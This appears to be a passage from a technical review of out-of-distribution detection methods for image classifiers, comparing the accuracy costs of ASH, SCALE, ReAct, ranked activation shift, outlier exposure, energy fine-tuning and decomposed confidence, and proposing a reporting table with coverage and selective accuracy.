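Removing 65% of the features with ASH-S lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 76.01%. Removing 90% lowered it to 74.98%, and removing 99% lowered it to about 65%. With 90% removed, replacing the remaining features with random numbers between 0 and 10 still left accuracy at 73.5%. The predicted label evidently depends much more on which features are large than on their exact values.

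Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, found that multiplying features helps detection while removing some of them hurts it. Their method, SCALE, therefore multiplies all the features by the same factor and removes none. They argue that this can't change the predicted class because it keeps the logits in the same order.

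That is strictly true only if the last layer has no constant terms. Suppose the weighted sums for two classes are 2.0 and 1.9, and the constants are 0 and 0.2. The logits are 2.0 and 2.1, so the second class wins. Tripling the features triples the weighted sums but not the constants, so the logits become 6.0 and 5.9 and the first class wins. Such cases must be rare or cancel out on ImageNet, since the accuracy Xu and colleagues list doesn't change.

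Guglielmo and Masana (2026) present the newest method here in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sort each training image's features by size and average the values at each rank. For a new image, they replace the largest feature with the average largest value, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of feature values, in a different arrangement.

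The method has little effect on accuracy. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the largest fall was 0.21 percentage points, from 86.37% to 86.16% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy rose very slightly in two of the eight, so the method changes some predicted labels, but the gains and losses nearly cancel.

The table compares the published costs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when the label comes from the altered features.

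| Method | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 90th percentile | 75.08% | 73.75% | Sun and colleagues |
| ReAct | 76.18% | 75.58% | Xu and colleagues |
| ASH-B, 65% removed | 76.13% | 74.12% | Djurisic and colleagues |
| ASH-S, 90% removed | 76.13% | 74.98% | Djurisic and colleagues |
| ASH-S, 85% removed | 76.18% | 75.51% | Xu and colleagues |
| SCALE | 76.18% | 76.18% | Xu and colleagues |
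| Ranked activation shift | 76.17% | 76.04% | Guglielmo and Masana |

Djurisic and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy for ReAct, from 76.13% to 73.75%. Sun and colleagues also report 73.75% with ReAct, but their unclipped network reached only 75.08%. The larger drop therefore probably comes from combining two test set-ups, which would overstate it by about one percentage point.

### Keeping the original label

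A system can avoid all of these accuracy losses by labeling each image from its original features and using the altered features only for the out-of-distribution score, as Sun and colleagues suggest.

The extra computation is one more pass through the last layer. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this adds about 2 million multiplications to the network's roughly 4 billion, or 0.05%.

Djurisic and colleagues prefer a single pipeline and call a parallel set-up cumbersome. This objection is weak when a method alters only the last features. It is stronger when a method alters earlier ones, because a parallel set-up then has to run all the later layers twice. Earlier changes can also reduce accuracy far more if the predicted label depends on them. When Djurisic and colleagues moved ASH to the third of the ResNet's four blocks, adding the scaling factor lowered accuracy from 75% to 5%.

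Published accuracy columns don't always show which features were used to predict the label. Zhang and colleagues list 76.18% for every post-hoc method they tested on ImageNet, including ReAct and ASH, as one would expect if the labels came from the unaltered network. Xu and colleagues follow the same benchmark with the same kind of network but list lower accuracy for ReAct and ASH.

Detection methods also differ in computing time. Zhang and colleagues found that softmax, max-logit and ReAct added little to the network's running time, while ASH and nearest neighbours were among the methods that could increase it by orders of magnitude. The slowdown with ASH may come from the implementation, since Djurisic and colleagues describe its overhead as slight.

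### Retraining the classifier

When a method changes the network's weights, keeping the original classifier's labels requires running that classifier alongside the new one. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning both change the weights, using a large collection of auxiliary images that show none of the known classes. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on these images.

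Energy fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues proposed, pushes the energy scores of ordinary and auxiliary images apart. With s as an image's energy score, it adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

0.1 × [average of max(0, a − s)² over ordinary images + average of max(0, s − b)² over auxiliary images]

The training penalizes ordinary images that score below a and auxiliary images that score above b, where a is higher than b. Liu and colleagues trained an existing classifier this way for ten more passes through the data. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold.

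| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unfamiliar accepted | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Unfamiliar accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, energy score | 94.84% | 33.0% | 75.96% | 73.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.68% | 8.5% | 75.70% | 58.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 95.13% | 3.3% | 75.42% | 47.6% |

(The paper's text implies 95.02% instead of 95.13% for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.) On these datasets, both methods greatly improve detection while lowering accuracy by about half a point at most.

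The small gain on CIFAR-10 may come from extra training rather than from energy. Xu and colleagues gave an ImageNet network ten extra passes of ordinary training, and its accuracy rose from 76.13% to 76.84%. Their own training method, which gives more weight to images with typical features, reached 76.74% after the same number of passes. That is 0.6 points above the original network but 0.1 below the network with ordinary extra training, which is the fairer comparison. The extra training also accounted for about half of the improvement in detecting the harder unknown classes.

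Outlier exposure has reduced accuracy more in other experiments. When Wang, Vaze and Han trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.45% with ordinary training and 94.16% with outlier exposure, while the softmax score's average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. But on tasks with only a few of the CIFAR-10 classes, outlier exposure raised accuracy by about 0.7 to 1.7 points.

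On ImageNet, the benefit mostly disappeared. With scene photographs from Places as the auxiliary images, max-logit's AUROC rose from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier new classes and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the harder ones, but its AUROC for detecting renditions fell from 86.7% to 80.5%. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the earlier success largely to auxiliary images that resembled the test images. It is hard to find a collection that covers everything an ImageNet classifier might receive, and a wildlife project would have the same difficulty with future camera sites.

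Decomposed confidence, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed, uses no auxiliary images. It replaces each logit with a quotient:

zₖ = hₖ(x) / g(x)

Here hₖ measures how well the image matches class k, and g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that all the classes share. g is meant to behave like the probability that the image is in-distribution, but training doesn't force it to. After training, the largest hₖ is used as the score. Dividing every hₖ by the same positive g can't change the predicted label, so any loss of accuracy comes from training the network in this form.

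The version that measures the match by an angle reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.6% to 72.2% on DomainNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Randomly switching off 70% of the features during training cut the CIFAR-100 drop to about one point but made this version worse at detection.

Zhang and colleagues give a wider view. Their ordinary networks and retrained ones reached these accuracies:

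| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.82% | – |
| Decomposed confidence | 94.70% | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| RotPred (also learns to predict rotations) | 95.35% | 76.03% | 86.37% | 76.55% |
| ARPL (learns points far from each class) | 93.66% | 70.70% | 83.95% | 75.87% |
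| UDG (learns from unlabelled outside images) | 92.36% | 71.54% | 68.11% | – |

They conclude that most training methods lose less than one point of accuracy. This is a fair summary overall, but on CIFAR-100, seven of the twelve methods with a published accuracy lost more than that. Small differences on CIFAR-10 mean little, because the ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs.

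Losing accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. On ImageNet, decomposed confidence lost 1.3 points of accuracy, and its AUROC on the harder unknown classes was 70.8%, against 76.0% for softmax on the ordinary network. Training with AugMix's altered images raised accuracy to 77.6% and softmax's AUROC to 77.5%. Part of AugMix's gain may come from longer training, since Xu and colleagues list twice as many passes for it as for the ordinary network.

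Softmax, the logit scores, energy, the feature distances and ViM leave full accuracy unchanged. ReAct, ASH and ranked activation shift can do the same if the system keeps the original network's predicted labels, and SCALE changes accuracy very little even without them. Outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and decomposed confidence can lower accuracy, usually by a few tenths of a point to three points, and other retraining methods can lower it much more. With every method, the threshold still rejects some correctly classified images.

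### A form that shows the costs

Five numbers are enough to show these losses: accuracy on all ordinary images, coverage and selective accuracy on ordinary images, and coverage and selective accuracy on shifted images. Multiplying coverage by selective accuracy gives the share of all images in each set that are accepted and classified correctly. The table also needs a column for the original classifier with no rejection, because without it readers couldn't see any accuracy lost through retraining.

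Wang, Vaze and Han propose a combined measure, outlier-aware accuracy, to reconcile the goals of detecting shifts and coping with them. A single number makes methods easy to rank, but it can't show which of these drawbacks a method has.

Hsu and colleagues report most of the required details for their DomainNet experiment. The shifted images are sketches of known classes, and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary photographs.

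| | Original network, no rejection | Original network, softmax | Decomposed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full accuracy on photographs | 73.6% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Coverage of photographs | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Selective accuracy on photographs | 73.6% | missing (72.2% to 77.5%) | missing (70.7% to 76.0%) |
| Coverage of sketches | 100% | 79.9% | 62.5% |
| Selective accuracy on sketches | missing | missing | missing |

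The ranges in brackets are calculated from the other numbers. Of 1,000 photographs, the retrained network labels 722 correctly and the threshold rejects 50. If all 50 were mislabelled, selective accuracy would be 722/950, or 76.0%. If all 50 were labelled correctly, it would be 672/950, or 70.7%. Decomposed confidence therefore gives between 14 and 64 fewer correct labels per 1,000 photographs than the original network with no rejections, while softmax gives between 0 and 50 fewer.

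Computing the published score also means changing the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, which requires a gradient calculation and a second run of the whole network. The label can come from the first run, so this step adds computing time but needn't lower accuracy further.

The most important gap is in the last row. Decomposed confidence rejects 174 more sketches per 1,000 than softmax does. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the network mislabelled most of them. DomainNet has labels for its sketches, so filling in this row would only have required comparing those labels with the network's predictions.
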